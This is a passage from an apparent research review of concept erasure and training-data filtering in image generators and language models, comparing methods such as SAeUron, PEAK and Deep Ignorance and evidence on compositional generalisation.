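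At most denoising steps, a simple classifier using an average of only 1.9 selected features per object could identify what the model was drawing. Cywiński and Deja removed the prompt's influence from this test by using the activity from the model's blank-prompt prediction. But the classifier also did much better than guessing with the same number of randomly chosen features. Information about the object is evidently available in many places, so finding it in a feature is weak evidence that the feature matters for drawing the object.

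SAeUron erased styles in 96.8 percent of pictures and preserved other styles and objects in about 98 percent. It erased objects in only 84.2 percent and preserved the picture's style in 76.8 percent. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) reported that searching for prompts that bring erased concepts back cut the method's erasure rate for objects from 83.7 to 34.2 percent. Cywiński and Deja had called it highly robust to such prompts.

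### Why acting on features can spoil the picture

Cassano and colleagues also studied how SAeUron's intervention affects the network by recording activity with and without it at positions where the autoencoder detected an object. With a typical multiplier, 27.6 percent of the values fell outside the model's normal range. The length of the activity vectors was usually around 100 but sometimes reached 1,000.

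Using the earlier numbers, suppose the donkey feature contributes to one coordinate and grass to another, so that the original activity is (3, 2). Changing the donkey feature from 3 to −6 gives (−6, 2). The length grows from 3.6 to 6.3, and the later layers never learned to process activity like this.

An automatic evaluator found visible flaws, such as grey blobs, in 57 percent of SAeUron's pictures and in 2 percent of the unedited model's. In a smaller check on SAEmnesia, a related method that assigns each concept its own feature, 18 people together judged 90.7 percent of the pictures flawed, while the evaluator flagged only 39.5 percent.

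The team's alternative uses the features only to detect where a horse appears, then replaces the activity at those positions with activity from a part of the same picture that has no horse. All the values then come from the model itself, and flaws fell to 16.3 percent. The erased share was 85.4 percent, about the same as SAeUron's 87.2 percent in the same test.

But this worked only when the program also replaced the positions next to the detected ones. When it replaced only the detected positions, it erased just 49.1 percent of objects, probably because information about an object spreads beyond the positions where the feature is active. Good detection also doesn't guarantee erasure on every model. On SDXL Turbo, a faster version of Stable Diffusion XL, replacement erased only 14.4 percent of objects, and acting on the features erased 13.9 percent.

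Cassano and colleagues point to similar problems in language models. In one study they cite, changing features to make a model refuse more harmful requests also lowered its scores on unrelated tests, whichever features the researchers chose.

### Better features and permanent edits

One response is to train features that separate concepts better. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that related concepts often share features in an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Its method, SAEParate, adds a training term that makes feature activations more similar within a concept and more different between concepts. Unlike an ordinary sparse autoencoder, SAEParate needs labelled concepts.

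The gain was largest for combinations. To erase "dogs in cartoon style", a method should leave cartoon flowers and dogs in other styles alone. Averaged over erasing the combination and preserving the rest, SAEParate scored 94.5 percent, SalUn 65.7 percent and SAeUron 56.9 percent. Three teams have published scores for SAeUron on single objects, and they differ noticeably:

| Method | Scores published by | Object erased | Other objects preserved | Styles preserved |
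|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | Cywiński and Deja | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |
| SAeUron | Cassano and colleagues | 87.2% | 85.6% | 74.1% |
| SAeUron | Kim and colleagues | 78.8% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| SAeUron's features with replacement | Cassano and colleagues | 85.4% | 81.1% | 86.6% |
| SAEParate | Kim and colleagues | 95.2% | 95.9% | 94.3% |

SAEParate reduced the overlap between the features selected for different objects to zero. But it doesn't change the generator, so the overlap that κ measures inside the denoiser remains. Like SAeUron, SAEParate runs alongside the model, and anyone who downloads the model can run it without SAEParate.

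PEAK avoids that weakness by using features to guide a change in the weights. The program compares a trainable copy of the denoiser, with weights $\theta$, to the original, with weights $\theta_0$. If $F$ is the set of features selected for the concept, training lowers

$$\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i\in F}z_i(\theta)^2+\frac{\lambda}{|\bar F|}\sum_{i\in \bar F}\big(z_i(\theta)-z_i(\theta_0)\big)^2$$

averaged over pictures and positions, where $\bar F$ contains all the other features. The first term drives the concept's features to zero and the second keeps the rest as they were. Afterwards the developer can discard the autoencoder.

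When PEAK erased the cartoon dog Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised him fell from 94.8 percent to zero, while recognition of other concepts stayed at about 94 percent. When it erased Van Gogh's style, recognition of the style fell from 95.0 to 13.7 percent. However, the loss depends on activity at a single layer, so it does not alter the later layers. It also trains the model against one particular detector, and the model could learn to represent the concept in a form that the detector misses.

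The method in *Concept Acupuncturist* changes even less of the model. Xiahou and colleagues start from four publicly available autoencoders for SDXL Turbo, each trained on a different cross-attention block, and choose the block with the highest-scoring feature for the concept. They suppress the relevant features, calculate the block's resulting output, and train the block to produce that output directly. They compare the result with other methods on nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes. The table gives the average share of pictures in which a classifier no longer found the concept.

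| Method | SDXL Turbo, one step | SDXL Turbo, four steps | Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 17.2% | 28.2% | 41.6% | 73.3% |
| UCE | 41.5% | 31.7% | 45.0% | 66.2% |
| ConceptPrune | 38.8% | 45.0% | 77.9% | 51.3% |
| SAeUron | 43.7% | 22.9% | 42.1% | 97.4% |
| Concept Acupuncturist | 80.0% | 69.1% | 89.2% | 95.4% |

The one-step column partly reflects the model's own failures, because the unedited SDXL Turbo already scored 17.8 percent. SAeUron scored 97.4 percent on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but ruined the pictures, with an FID of 266.8 compared with 82.3 for Concept Acupuncturist. Even the new method erased parachutes from SDXL Turbo less than half the time. Xiahou and colleagues suspect that parachutes don't separate neatly into a few features. Churches were difficult for a similar reason, since suppressing any one of the five most active features failed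 to remove them.

### From a map to lasting removal

The argument that localisation leads to durable erasure needs four premises:

1. A limited set of weights holds the information for drawing the concept.
2. Localisation methods find those weights, not just places where the concept is detectable or controllable.
3. Once an edit has changed them, the model has no other way to draw the concept.
4. Other concepts depend little on the same weights.

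An image generator may store some concepts, but not others, in a small part of its network. Picasso's style and Batman look more concentrated than Van Gogh's style and animals, but that evidence is about where a prompt has its effect, so it only indirectly supports a claim about where the concept is stored.

The second is the weakest. Tracing, LocoGen and the attention measure all start from a prompt, so they tend to find places where words take effect. UCE edits such places, and the model keeps most of its ability to draw the concept. In language models, the link between tracing and editing is weak even for control. Earlier work had traced facts in GPT-J to its middle layers, but Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that tracing gave almost no guidance about which layer to edit to replace a fact.

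The third premise may fail if a network stores a concept more than once. In the toy network, deleting one copy changes nothing. A second copy that worked only when the picture already contained an outline would be more misleading, because deleting the first would stop every prompt that says "donkey" from producing one, and the erasure would look complete even though the second copy remained.

Localisation has helped most with the fourth premise. Jiang and colleagues compared PEAK with STEREO and AdvUnlearn, which do not use a map of where the concept is stored. When a program with access to the weights searched for prompts that would restore nudity, it succeeded 16.1 percent of the time against PEAK, 15.3 percent against STEREO and 17.0 percent against AdvUnlearn. PEAK was about as robust as the other two, but it produced better pictures on ordinary prompts, with an FID of 41.6 compared with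 54.2 for STEREO and 49.1 for AdvUnlearn (lower is better). Zarei and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning five blocks instead of 28 erased concepts about as well and did less damage. So far, knowing where to edit has made erasure more precise but has not clearly made it last longer.

These results also do not show whether erased concepts would return after further training. Jiang and colleagues call an erasure "persistent" if it resists prompts designed to recover the concept. Xiahou and colleagues say that the provider is not responsible for what happens when someone modifies released weights.

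### Evidence that would support a claim of removal

Some researchers have begun to look for removal inside the network. Xiahou and colleagues propose a score based on the 20 most active features before and after an edit:

$$\text{FO}=\frac{(1-r_c)+r_{\neg c}}{2}$$

Here $r_c$ is the share of those features that stay the same on prompts with the erased concept, and $r_{\neg c}$ is the share that stay the same on other prompts. If 2 of the 20 features stay the same on prompts with donkeys and 18 stay the same on other prompts, the score is (0.9 + 0.9)/2 = 0.9.

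Concept Acupuncturist averaged 0.90 on this score, better than ConceptPrune's 0.58, but it was slightly less robust. Prompts designed to restore the erased concepts succeeded 12.9 percent of the time against Concept Acupuncturist and 8.3 percent against ConceptPrune. The test was mild, since the same prompts succeeded only 31.1 percent of the time on the unedited model. Xiahou and colleagues acknowledge that the score may favour methods based on sparse autoencoders, and they offer it as a diagnostic. The score also relies on an autoencoder trained before the edit, so it might miss a concept that the edited model represents in a new way.

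A more convincing study would train a new detector on the edited model. Like the earlier probes, the detector would need a baseline from a comparison model trained without the concept. If it found donkeys no more easily in the edited model than in the comparison model, that would be evidence against a hidden copy.

The researchers would also have to show that the edit worked because the map identified the right weights. They could name those weights in advance, then compare the edit with an equally large edit to weights elsewhere in the network. If both edits suppressed donkeys equally well, the map would not have helped. Some tests should also avoid the concept's name, since the toy network's switch passes any test that relies on the name.

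The hardest test is relearning. The edited model should relearn donkeys no faster than the comparison model learns them, and fine-tuning on horses should not bring donkeys back. Training a full-sized comparison model takes a lot of compute, but Pham and colleagues' handwritten-digit models show that researchers can build both an edited model and its comparison model at a small scale with little compute. A later section discusses another approach, which is to decide before training where the model will store a concept.

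## What filtering the training data achieves

The most obvious alternative to erasing a concept is concept filtering, which aims to keep the model from learning it in the first place. A model trained on perfectly filtered data would meet the retraining standard but might still be able to generate the concept.

### Stable Diffusion 2

The best-known early case is Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, its developers trained it from scratch on part of LAION-5B. Before training, they filtered the pictures with a classifier that scores pornographic content from 0 to 1, using a cut-off of 0.1. They therefore excluded a picture with a score of 0.2, even though that score meant it was probably not pornographic.

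The filter worked partly by removing people. Stability AI admitted in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that it had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset" and that users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Within weeks it fine-tuned the model on less strictly filtered data and released version 2.1. The new cut-off of 0.98 excludes only pictures that the classifier rates as almost certainly unsafe.

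*Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024), a comparison of three Stable Diffusion versions, found that version 2.1 drew less sexual content than version 1.5 when prompts explicitly asked for it, though some remained. It attributes the reduction to the filter, but version 2 also came with a new text encoder. Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, told reporters that the model had become worse at imitating named artists because of how it encodes data, not because anyone had filtered the artists out (Fortune, 2022). Comparing released versions therefore can't isolate the effect of the filter.

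### One model, seven training sets

*No Safe Dose* isolates the effect of filtering much better. Friedrich and colleagues trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on seven sets of pictures, changing only the size of the set and the share of unsafe pictures. They used LlavaGuard, an image classifier, to identify unsafe pictures in nine categories, including nudity, violence, weapons and disasters. To raise the unsafe share above its natural level of 1.2 percent, they repeated unsafe pictures or used fewer safe ones.

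Each model then made 10,000 pictures, 1,000 from harmless prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts meant to produce unsafe pictures. The last column of the table gives the share that LlavaGuard flagged.

| Size of training set | Unsafe share | Unsafe pictures, with repeats | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.9 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.2 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
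| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |

Three other classifiers gave different rates but ranked the large sets in the same order. The difference between the first two rows is also too consistent to be luck. Friedrich and colleagues trained five models on each of those sets, from different random starts. The filtered models averaged between 14.5 and 19.3 percent, and the unfiltered ones between 21.6 and 22.0 percent. (In both published grids of results the first row is identical to the first column, which looks like a copying error, so these ranges are approximate.)

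The share of unsafe pictures in the training set matters more than their number. The models in the second and last rows trained on the same 96,000 unsafe pictures, but the one with the smaller training set, where those pictures made up a larger share, produced unsafe pictures more often. This may simply be because it saw unsafe pictures more often during training. Every model trained on 25.6 million examples, counting repeats. At a share of 1.2 percent, about 310,000 of those examples were unsafe, whether the set contained one million pictures or eight million, compared with about 2.5 million at 9.6 percent.

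To separate the effects of share and exposure, the team trained another model with a share of 0.6 percent for twice as long. Its unsafe rate was 18.4 percent halfway through and 18.8 percent at the end, so doubling its exposure made almost no difference. By the end, it had trained on as many unsafe examples as the 1.2 percent model, which had an unsafe rate of 20.0 percent on the same prompts. This is only weak evidence that share matters more than exposure, because the 1.2-point gap is between single runs and each rate has a standard error of about 0.6 points.

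Friedrich and colleagues summarise the relationship with a curve, where $p$ is the unsafe share of the training set and $q$ the unsafe share of the output, both in percent:

$$q(p)=16.6+10.6\,\frac{p^{1.16}}{1.2^{1.16}+p^{1.16}}$$

The curve is steepest when the unsafe share is near zero. Halving the share from 9.6 to 4.8 percent lowers the predicted rate only from 26.3 to 25.4 percent, while halving it from 1.2 to 0.6 percent lowers the rate from 21.9 to 19.9 percent. Roughly cleaning a badly contaminated set would therefore achieve little. The curve has four adjustable numbers and the seven sets have only four different shares, so a close fit was almost guaranteed. The 0.6 percent model is a better check because it was not used in the fit. It scored 2.7 points above the filtered model on the same prompts, compared with a predicted gap of 3.3 points.

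### Who benefits from the filter

On harmless prompts, all seven models produced unsafe pictures about 1 percent of the time, with no trend. Filtering lowered the rate only on adversarial prompts, from 22.8 percent with the original collection to 18.3 percent, a reduction of about 20 percent. Friedrich and colleagues say that filtering removes about 35 percent of the adversarial risk, but they are comparing the filtered set with the one they had contaminated to 5 percent.

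This is a small gain by the effort standard. Someone drawing prompts at random from the adversarial list would need 12 attempts for a 95 percent chance of getting an unsafe picture from the unfiltered model, and 15 from the filtered one. Those figures cover any unsafe picture in nine broad categories, and a particular concept could take many more attempts.

Filtering cut the share of generated pictures flagged for nudity by 40 percent, from 4.5 to 2.7 percent, but the share flagged for violence fell only from 5.5 to 5.0 percent. Weapons made up 37.5 percent of the unsafe training pictures, yet removing them affected the output less than removing nudity did. Across the seven training sets, the shares of generated pictures flagged for hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship with the share of unsafe training pictures. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model needs examples to learn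 what nudity looks like, whereas hate depends on how people interpret a scene.

The filter did not measurably reduce image quality. FID varied only between 26.3 and 28.1 across the seven models, and the filtered model matched the unfiltered one on how well pictures fit their prompts and on a score that predicts people's preferences. But this filter removed only 1.2 percent of the training pictures. A stricter filter can remove a neighbouring concept along with its target, as Stable Diffusion 2's early trouble generating people showed.

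### The unsafe pictures that remain

The filtered model still produced unsafe pictures 16.6 percent of the time. To find out why, Friedrich and colleagues trained more models with stricter filters, different pictures or different text encoders. Each training set in this table excluded every picture that its filter had flagged.

| Training pictures | Filter | Text encoder | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
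| Synthetic | LlavaGuard | T5-Gemma | 16.6% |
| Synthetic | All four classifiers | T5-Gemma | 13.6% |
| Real | LlavaGuard | T5-Gemma | 23.1% |
| Synthetic | LlavaGuard | CLIP | 14.7% |
| Synthetic | LlavaGuard | SafeCLIP | 9.6% |

One explanation is that LlavaGuard missed unsafe pictures in the training set. Creţu and colleagues point out in their study of filtering images of children that nobody can validate a filter without a clear definition of the concept. The strictest filter discarded every picture that any of the four classifiers flagged. This removed another 14.7 percent of the set, but the rate fell by only 3 points. That fall could be partly chance, since filtered models from different random starts differed by more than 3 points.

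Friedrich and colleagues add that most of the other classifiers agreed with LlavaGuard on all but 1 percent of the pictures it had passed, which they consider far too few to matter. This argument is less convincing, because a share of 1.2 percent raised the unsafe rate by 4 points in their experiment. The result from the strictest filter is better evidence, because most of the unsafe output remained even after that filter removed those pictures.

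The classifiers may also be wrong about the output. For the same filtered model, two of them flagged 9.2 percent of pictures and another flagged 19.3 percent. The training record is stronger evidence, because LlavaGuard flagged 33.5 percent of the filtered model's pictures a quarter of the way through training and 15.6 percent by the end. The model is very unlikely to have forgotten how to draw unsafe things during that time, so LlavaGuard was probably flagging malformed pictures. Friedrich and colleagues ran into this problem when too much fine-tuning filled one model's pictures with artefacts that set off the classifier. False alarms may therefore account for some of the 16.6 percent, and people would have to look at the flagged pictures to say how much.

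Synthetic training data is a less likely cause. The pictures in the main sets were made by Flux and Midjourney and might have carried over something from those models. But training on 1.5 million real pictures from MONET, the dataset by Aubin and colleagues, raised the rate to 23.1 percent. The smaller size of that set doesn't explain the rise, because a model trained on 769,000 synthetic pictures scored 15.3 percent. The team didn't train a model on real pictures that had passed all four classifiers, so pictures the filtering missed could still explain part of the rise.

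The text encoder clearly matters, but the filter doesn't change it, because its developers trained it separately on other data. Replacing ordinary CLIP with SafeCLIP, a version retrained to lose unsafe meanings, cut the rate by about a third. However, as with erasure methods that edit only the text encoder, the replacement may lead the image generator to avoid unsafe concepts without removing them.

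The team also tested whether a single "unsafe direction" in the default encoder's output was responsible. They averaged the vectors for 400 unsafe prompts and for 400 safe ones, and took the difference as the direction. With $u$ as that direction, scaled to length 1, they replaced each text vector $c$ with

$$c'=c-(c\cdot u)\,u$$

which removes the part of $c$ that lies along $u$. The unsafe rate was 15.6 percent before this change and 16.8 percent after it, a difference within the margin of error. Removing a random direction gave 15.4 percent. This rules out one simple mechanism, but the encoder could still carry unsafe meanings in many directions at once.

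The remaining possible explanation is composition, in which the denoiser assembles unsafe pictures from individually safe parts. Friedrich and colleagues favour it, but they reached it by elimination and didn't test it directly. The pattern of failures is at least compatible with it. When they ran 256 prompts 16 times each through the filtered model, 57 percent of the prompts never produced an unsafe picture, 40 percent sometimes did and only 2 percent always did.

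### Fine-tuning a filtered model

Later training can make a filtered model less safe, even though the model has no erasure to undo. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered and unfiltered models on about 3,100 attractive pictures that all four classifiers had labeled safe. The filtered model's unsafe rate rose from 16.6 to 25.3 percent, which is higher than the unfiltered model's 20.6 percent before fine-tuning. The unfiltered model's rate rose to 26.6 percent, so the gap between the two models shrank from 4 points to 1.3.

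The original run lasted 20,000 steps, or more than 1,600 passes through the same few pictures, and could have damaged the model, but a run of 1,000 steps produced the same 8.7-point rise. The model with SafeCLIP as its encoder also became less safe, with its rate rising from 9.2 to 18.6 percent, but it kept most of its advantage.

The cause is uncertain. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that this fine-tuning makes a model more capable and its pictures more realistic, and that more realistic pictures are more likely to count as unsafe. If so, the fine-tuning improved the model's drawing in general, including of things the filter was supposed to prevent, rather than bringing back a concept.

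A similar effect may occur in released models. The team ran its prompts through 17 open-weight generators released between October 2022 and early 2026, and the unsafe rate rose by about 6 points a year, though the trend is loose (rank correlation 0.58). The rates for hate and self-harm rose fastest, while the rate for nudity stayed flat, as expected if developers filter their data for nudity and little else. But developers also differ in what they try to prevent, and few publish enough about their training data to check whether filtering explains the pattern.

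### Filtering text instead of pictures

Filtering has worked better in language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without text about dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and dangerous applications. Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist. In one version, a classifier then decided which of those documents to discard. The strictest version discarded all of them, about 8 percent of the documents in the main training phase. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

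The team tested the models with a public quiz that uses harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably fall.

They then trained the filtered models on biology papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens (words or fragments of words). The models improved but still scored below the unfiltered model, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning the filtered models on harmless Wikipedia articles did not change their scores, but in the image generator, harmless fine-tuning had removed most of the benefit of filtering.

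The filtered models could still use the missing information when it was supplied, answering questions nearly as well as the unfiltered model if given the summary of a relevant paper. O'Brien and colleagues could prevent this by also training the models to scramble their internal activity on the topic, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and supplied text.

EleutherAI, which led the *Deep Ignorance* project, describes the result as tamper-resistance rather than tamper-robustness, because enough good data would eventually restore the knowledge. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that someone who already had suitable data could reverse the filtering with less than 100 dollars of computing. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 training steps is not very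 many, but argue that the data is harder to obtain than the computing. The quiz and its accompanying papers cost more than 200,000 dollars to put together.

Filtering looks much weaker when measured by how much data a model needs to learn the filtered material. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text from the training data of models with up to a billion weights. They then counted how much medical text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. The largest model needed only about 100,000 tokens. When they also ran gradient ascent on medical documents at regular intervals during training, the largest model needed about 2.1 million.

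The gap between 100,000 and 300 million tokens probably has more than one cause. Predicting the next word of a medical paper depends partly on vocabulary and style, which a model can learn faster than the facts needed for a quiz. Glarou and Jaggi also trained their largest model on about 20 billion tokens, compared with 550 billion for *Deep Ignorance*, so their filtered model had to catch up with a weaker unfiltered model.

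Even so, these results favour filtering over editing. In the same experiment, a model that was filtered and then edited needed only about 1.5 times as many tokens as one that was only filtered. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, likewise consider filtering the safer option while safeguards added after training remain weak.

### Why filtering might last longer for text

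O'Brien and colleagues offer an explanation, which they label as speculation. Scientific facts are precise and appear in a small part of the training data, so a model that never reads them can't easily work them out, whereas it can be rude without any special knowledge. Models trained on data with toxic text filtered out were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour, and some were easier to manipulate with prompts.

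Pictures may fall somewhere between the two. Filtering reduced nudity more than hate, which fits the idea that specific visual knowledge is easier to withhold. But a filtered image generator has still been trained on images of people, skin, blood-red paint and many poses, and it may need little more to produce something unsafe, whereas a language model trained on general texts about cells and viruses still lacks the result of a particular experiment. This comparison is conjecture too, since nobody has run the same test on both kinds of model.

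Adding a missing visual concept can also take little training. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained an image generator on 9.1 million photographs after filtering out paintings, drawings and most other art, and used a text encoder that had never been trained on pictures. They then taught the model the styles of 17 artists with LoRA files, using between 9 and 50 paintings for each. In a comparison with Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name, 76.2 percent of participants thought the new model matched the style better.

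Some of the photographs contained art. In a manual check of 10,000, Ren and colleagues found no paintings but 71 pictures with other art, such as sculptures and logos. At that rate, the full set would contain about 65,000 such pictures. A style may also be unusually easy to learn, because it mostly changes how a model renders things it can already draw. An unfamiliar object could take many more examples.

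| | Image generators | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| After filtering | 16.6% of outputs unsafe, compared with 20.6% unfiltered | Chance-level scores on the harder form of the quiz |
| After harmless fine-tuning | 25.3% of outputs unsafe | Scores unchanged |
| After training on the missing material | Artists' styles learned from 9 to 50 paintings each | Scores still below the unfiltered model's after 300 million tokens |

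Some of the contrast in this table comes from differences between the tests. A quiz question has one right answer, and a model without the relevant facts scores at chance. *No Safe Dose* counts any picture that a classifier flags in any of nine categories, so a model can fail in many more ways. The harmless fine-tuning also differed. The image generator trained on pictures chosen to make its output look better, while nothing in the Wikipedia articles was likely to help with the biology quiz.

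Protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, suggest that the kind of fine-tuning matters. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion weights. This made the larger models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but not in other proteins. Training on the missing proteins restored the ability for less than 80 dollars. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on mutation data from non-viral proteins alone still closed 63 percent of its original gap to the unfiltered model. The model had become better at the task in general, as the filtered image generator may have done when it trained on attractive pictures.

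## Forbidden images made from permitted parts

Composition, or building a picture from parts learned separately, may explain why filtered image generators still draw unsafe pictures. None of the four standards of unlearning handles it well. The retraining standard doesn't cover combinations that were missing from the training data, such as a donkey in Van Gogh's style. The naming standard requires a list of the unwanted combinations, and 1,000 objects and 100 styles make 100,000 possible combinations. Under the every-prompt and effort standards, a Van Gogh donkey is a failure, but a developer can't meet those standards by deleting pictures of Van Gogh donkeys, because the training data contains none.

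### How the ability to combine arises

Researchers often study composition with small models and simple shapes because it is hard to prove that a web collection lacks a given combination. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained a diffusion model on large red circles and three other classes, each differing from large red circles in only one of shape, colour or size. They then tested it on the four combinations it had never seen. The model learned the three that were one change away from a training class at around the 20th pass through the data. It learned small blue triangles, which were two changes away, rather suddenly at around the 40th.

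Okawa and colleagues explain the sudden appearance by multiplication. A picture counts as a small blue triangle only if its size, colour and shape are all right. Suppose a model needs $n$ separate skills and has a probability $p$ of acquiring each one in any training step. The probability that it has all of them after $t$ steps is

$$P=\big(1-(1-p)^t\big)^n$$

With $p=0.05$ and three skills, the model has a 51 percent chance of having any one skill after 14 steps, but only a 13 percent chance of having all three. After 45 steps, the chances are 90 and 73 percent. The combination therefore seems to appear late and suddenly, although each skill improves steadily. The formula assumes that the model learns the skills independently and never forgets them. In the experiment, the model learned colour slowly, which held back the rest.

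A model may also be able to combine parts before it does so in response to ordinary requests. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then tested them on small blue ones. Ordinary requests began to work after about 8,000 training steps in some of the five runs, but never worked in others. When the researchers strengthened the input or adjusted the model's internal activity, all five runs produced small blue circles from about 6,000 steps. Similarly, a model trained on photographs of faces never drew women with hats on request within two million steps, but did when the researchers adjusted its internal activity. Most of this evidence comes from tiny synthetic pictures, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, but it is a good reason not to treat a failed request as proof that a model can't make a combination.

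The variety of the training data seems to matter more than its size. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models on a quarter, half or three quarters of the possible combinations of two properties and tested them on the rest. The table shows how often the models got one of the two properties right in the combinations left out of training.

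| Pair of properties | Property measured | Trained on 25% of combinations | Trained on 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Shape | 93.2% | 100% |
| Colour and number | Number | 38.2% | 97.4% |
| Position and shape | Shape | 12.9% | 100% |
| Size and shape | Size | 26.2% | 72.3% |
| Shape and number | Shape | 13.3% | 10.0% |

Another test of colour and shape used about 15,000 pictures in every training set. Accuracy on unseen pairs was near 40 percent when each shape had appeared in two colours on average, and 100 percent whenever the average was six or more. Adding more pictures of the same pairs did not consistently improve accuracy. The failure with shape and number is partly a measurement error, because most of those models' pictures contained touching objects, which the scoring program counted as one.

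The same models were much worse at going beyond the range of a single property. After training on circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels, they could draw circles of up to about 24 pixels but failed from 27. If larger generators behave the same way, deleting only the pictures that show a forbidden combination would achieve very little, because the model could still draw it as it does other unseen pairs. Deleting one of the parts altogether would be more likely to work.

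### From shapes to photographs

The evidence on natural pictures is thinner. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) tested a model trained on Flickr photographs with prompts for scenes missing from its training captions, such as a cow jumping over a candlestick. Two captions contained both "cow" and "candlestick", but neither described such a scene. The paper shows sample pictures but does not measure how well the model can produce these scenes.

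Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used photographs of celebrities to measure how often models combine features that never appeared together in training. They trained models on 4,000 pictures of blond people without glasses, plus a varying number of pictures of people with other hair colours wearing glasses. Blond people with glasses made up about 0.1 percent of the output when the training set included 750 pictures of people wearing glasses, and 1.5 percent when it included 1,000.

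This looks like a threshold, and Okawa and colleagues had found something similar. Their model learned to change colours after about ten pictures of one class, while changing shapes took more. They concluded that a developer filtering training data might not need to remove every picture of a concept, as long as the number left is below the threshold.

But the threshold depends on how someone uses the model. When Kale and colleagues tested what their models could do rather than what they tended to do, 250 pictures of glasses were enough for 27 percent of the output to combine glasses with black hair. With only 64 pictures, 9 percent of the output still did, so a user would need about 32 attempts for a 95 percent chance of success. A developer who looked for the threshold with ordinary requests would probably set it much too high.

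### Choosing which part to remove

If a model can combine any concepts it has learned, a developer who wants to prevent pictures that combine A and B has to keep it from learning one of them. To prevent pictures of donkeys in Van Gogh's style, the developer would have to remove either donkeys or Van Gogh from the training data. Removing donkeys would make the model worse at farm scenes, and removing Van Gogh would make it worse at sunflowers and starry skies in his style, though the developer had no reason to prevent any of those pictures.

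Deleting known child sexual abuse images from training data is necessary, but a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and adult pornography might still combine the two. Thorn and All Tech Is Human therefore recommend removing images of children from any training set that includes adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations. Creţu and colleagues also prefer to filter out images of children, because "a person under 18" is a narrower and clearer category than "sexually explicit conduct". However, a model trained without these images learns less about families, schools and much else. Removing explicit content has drawbacks too, and some pictures, such as children's medical images, are difficult to classify under either rule.

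OpenAI took the most drastic option with a public version of its GLIDE model, removing pictures of people from the training data, along with many pictures of violence and some hate symbols (*GLIDE*, 2021). The developers tuned their people detector to miss fewer than 1 percent of pictures with people, then ran it on a fresh sample of 1,024 pictures and found no people among those it had passed. They also tried hard to make the finished model draw people, but got no recognisable ones.

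This is the best result for filtering out a part, but it has limits. Even if the detector had found no people in any of the 1,024 pictures, the true share could still be 0.3 percent, or 300,000 in every 100 million. The released model was also small, with 300 million weights compared with 3.5 billion in the full GLIDE. When its developers used an unfiltered CLIP model to steer it, the pair produced some face-like objects. Another model can therefore supply the missing part, although the same CLIP model did about as well with a public generator that OpenAI had not filtered.

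The filter also made the model worse than an unfiltered one of the same size at drawing recycling symbols and orange triangles, which nobody had tried to remove. *GLIDE* suggests that the smaller training set was the cause. Creţu and colleagues point out that a generator that can't draw people is far less general than any existing commercial or open model. They wanted to know whether removing only images of children would be enough.

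### Filtering out pictures of children

Creţu and colleagues first needed a way to detect pictures of children. They compared more than 20 methods that used the picture, the caption or both, testing them on hand-labelled samples from two collections. CC3M is a fairly clean set of web pictures, and LAION-Face is a larger, messier set in which every picture contains a human face. Drawings of children and pictures showing only part of a child's body also counted as pictures of children.

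The best method on the CC3M sample found 93.9 percent of the pictures with children, but it also flagged 35.0 percent of those without. A different method did best on LAION-Face, finding 92.4 percent, but running it on the whole set one picture at a time would have taken an estimated 11,920 days. The team therefore used the CC3M method on both sets, and it found 87.3 percent on LAION-Face.

| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
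|---|---|---|
| Pictures before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Children detected | 93.9% | 87.3% |
| Share of all pictures removed | 27.2% | 26.7% |
| Pictures of children left (estimate) | 9,800 | 519,000 |

Only about 7 percent of CC3M's pictures show a child, so roughly three quarters of what the filter removed had no child in it.

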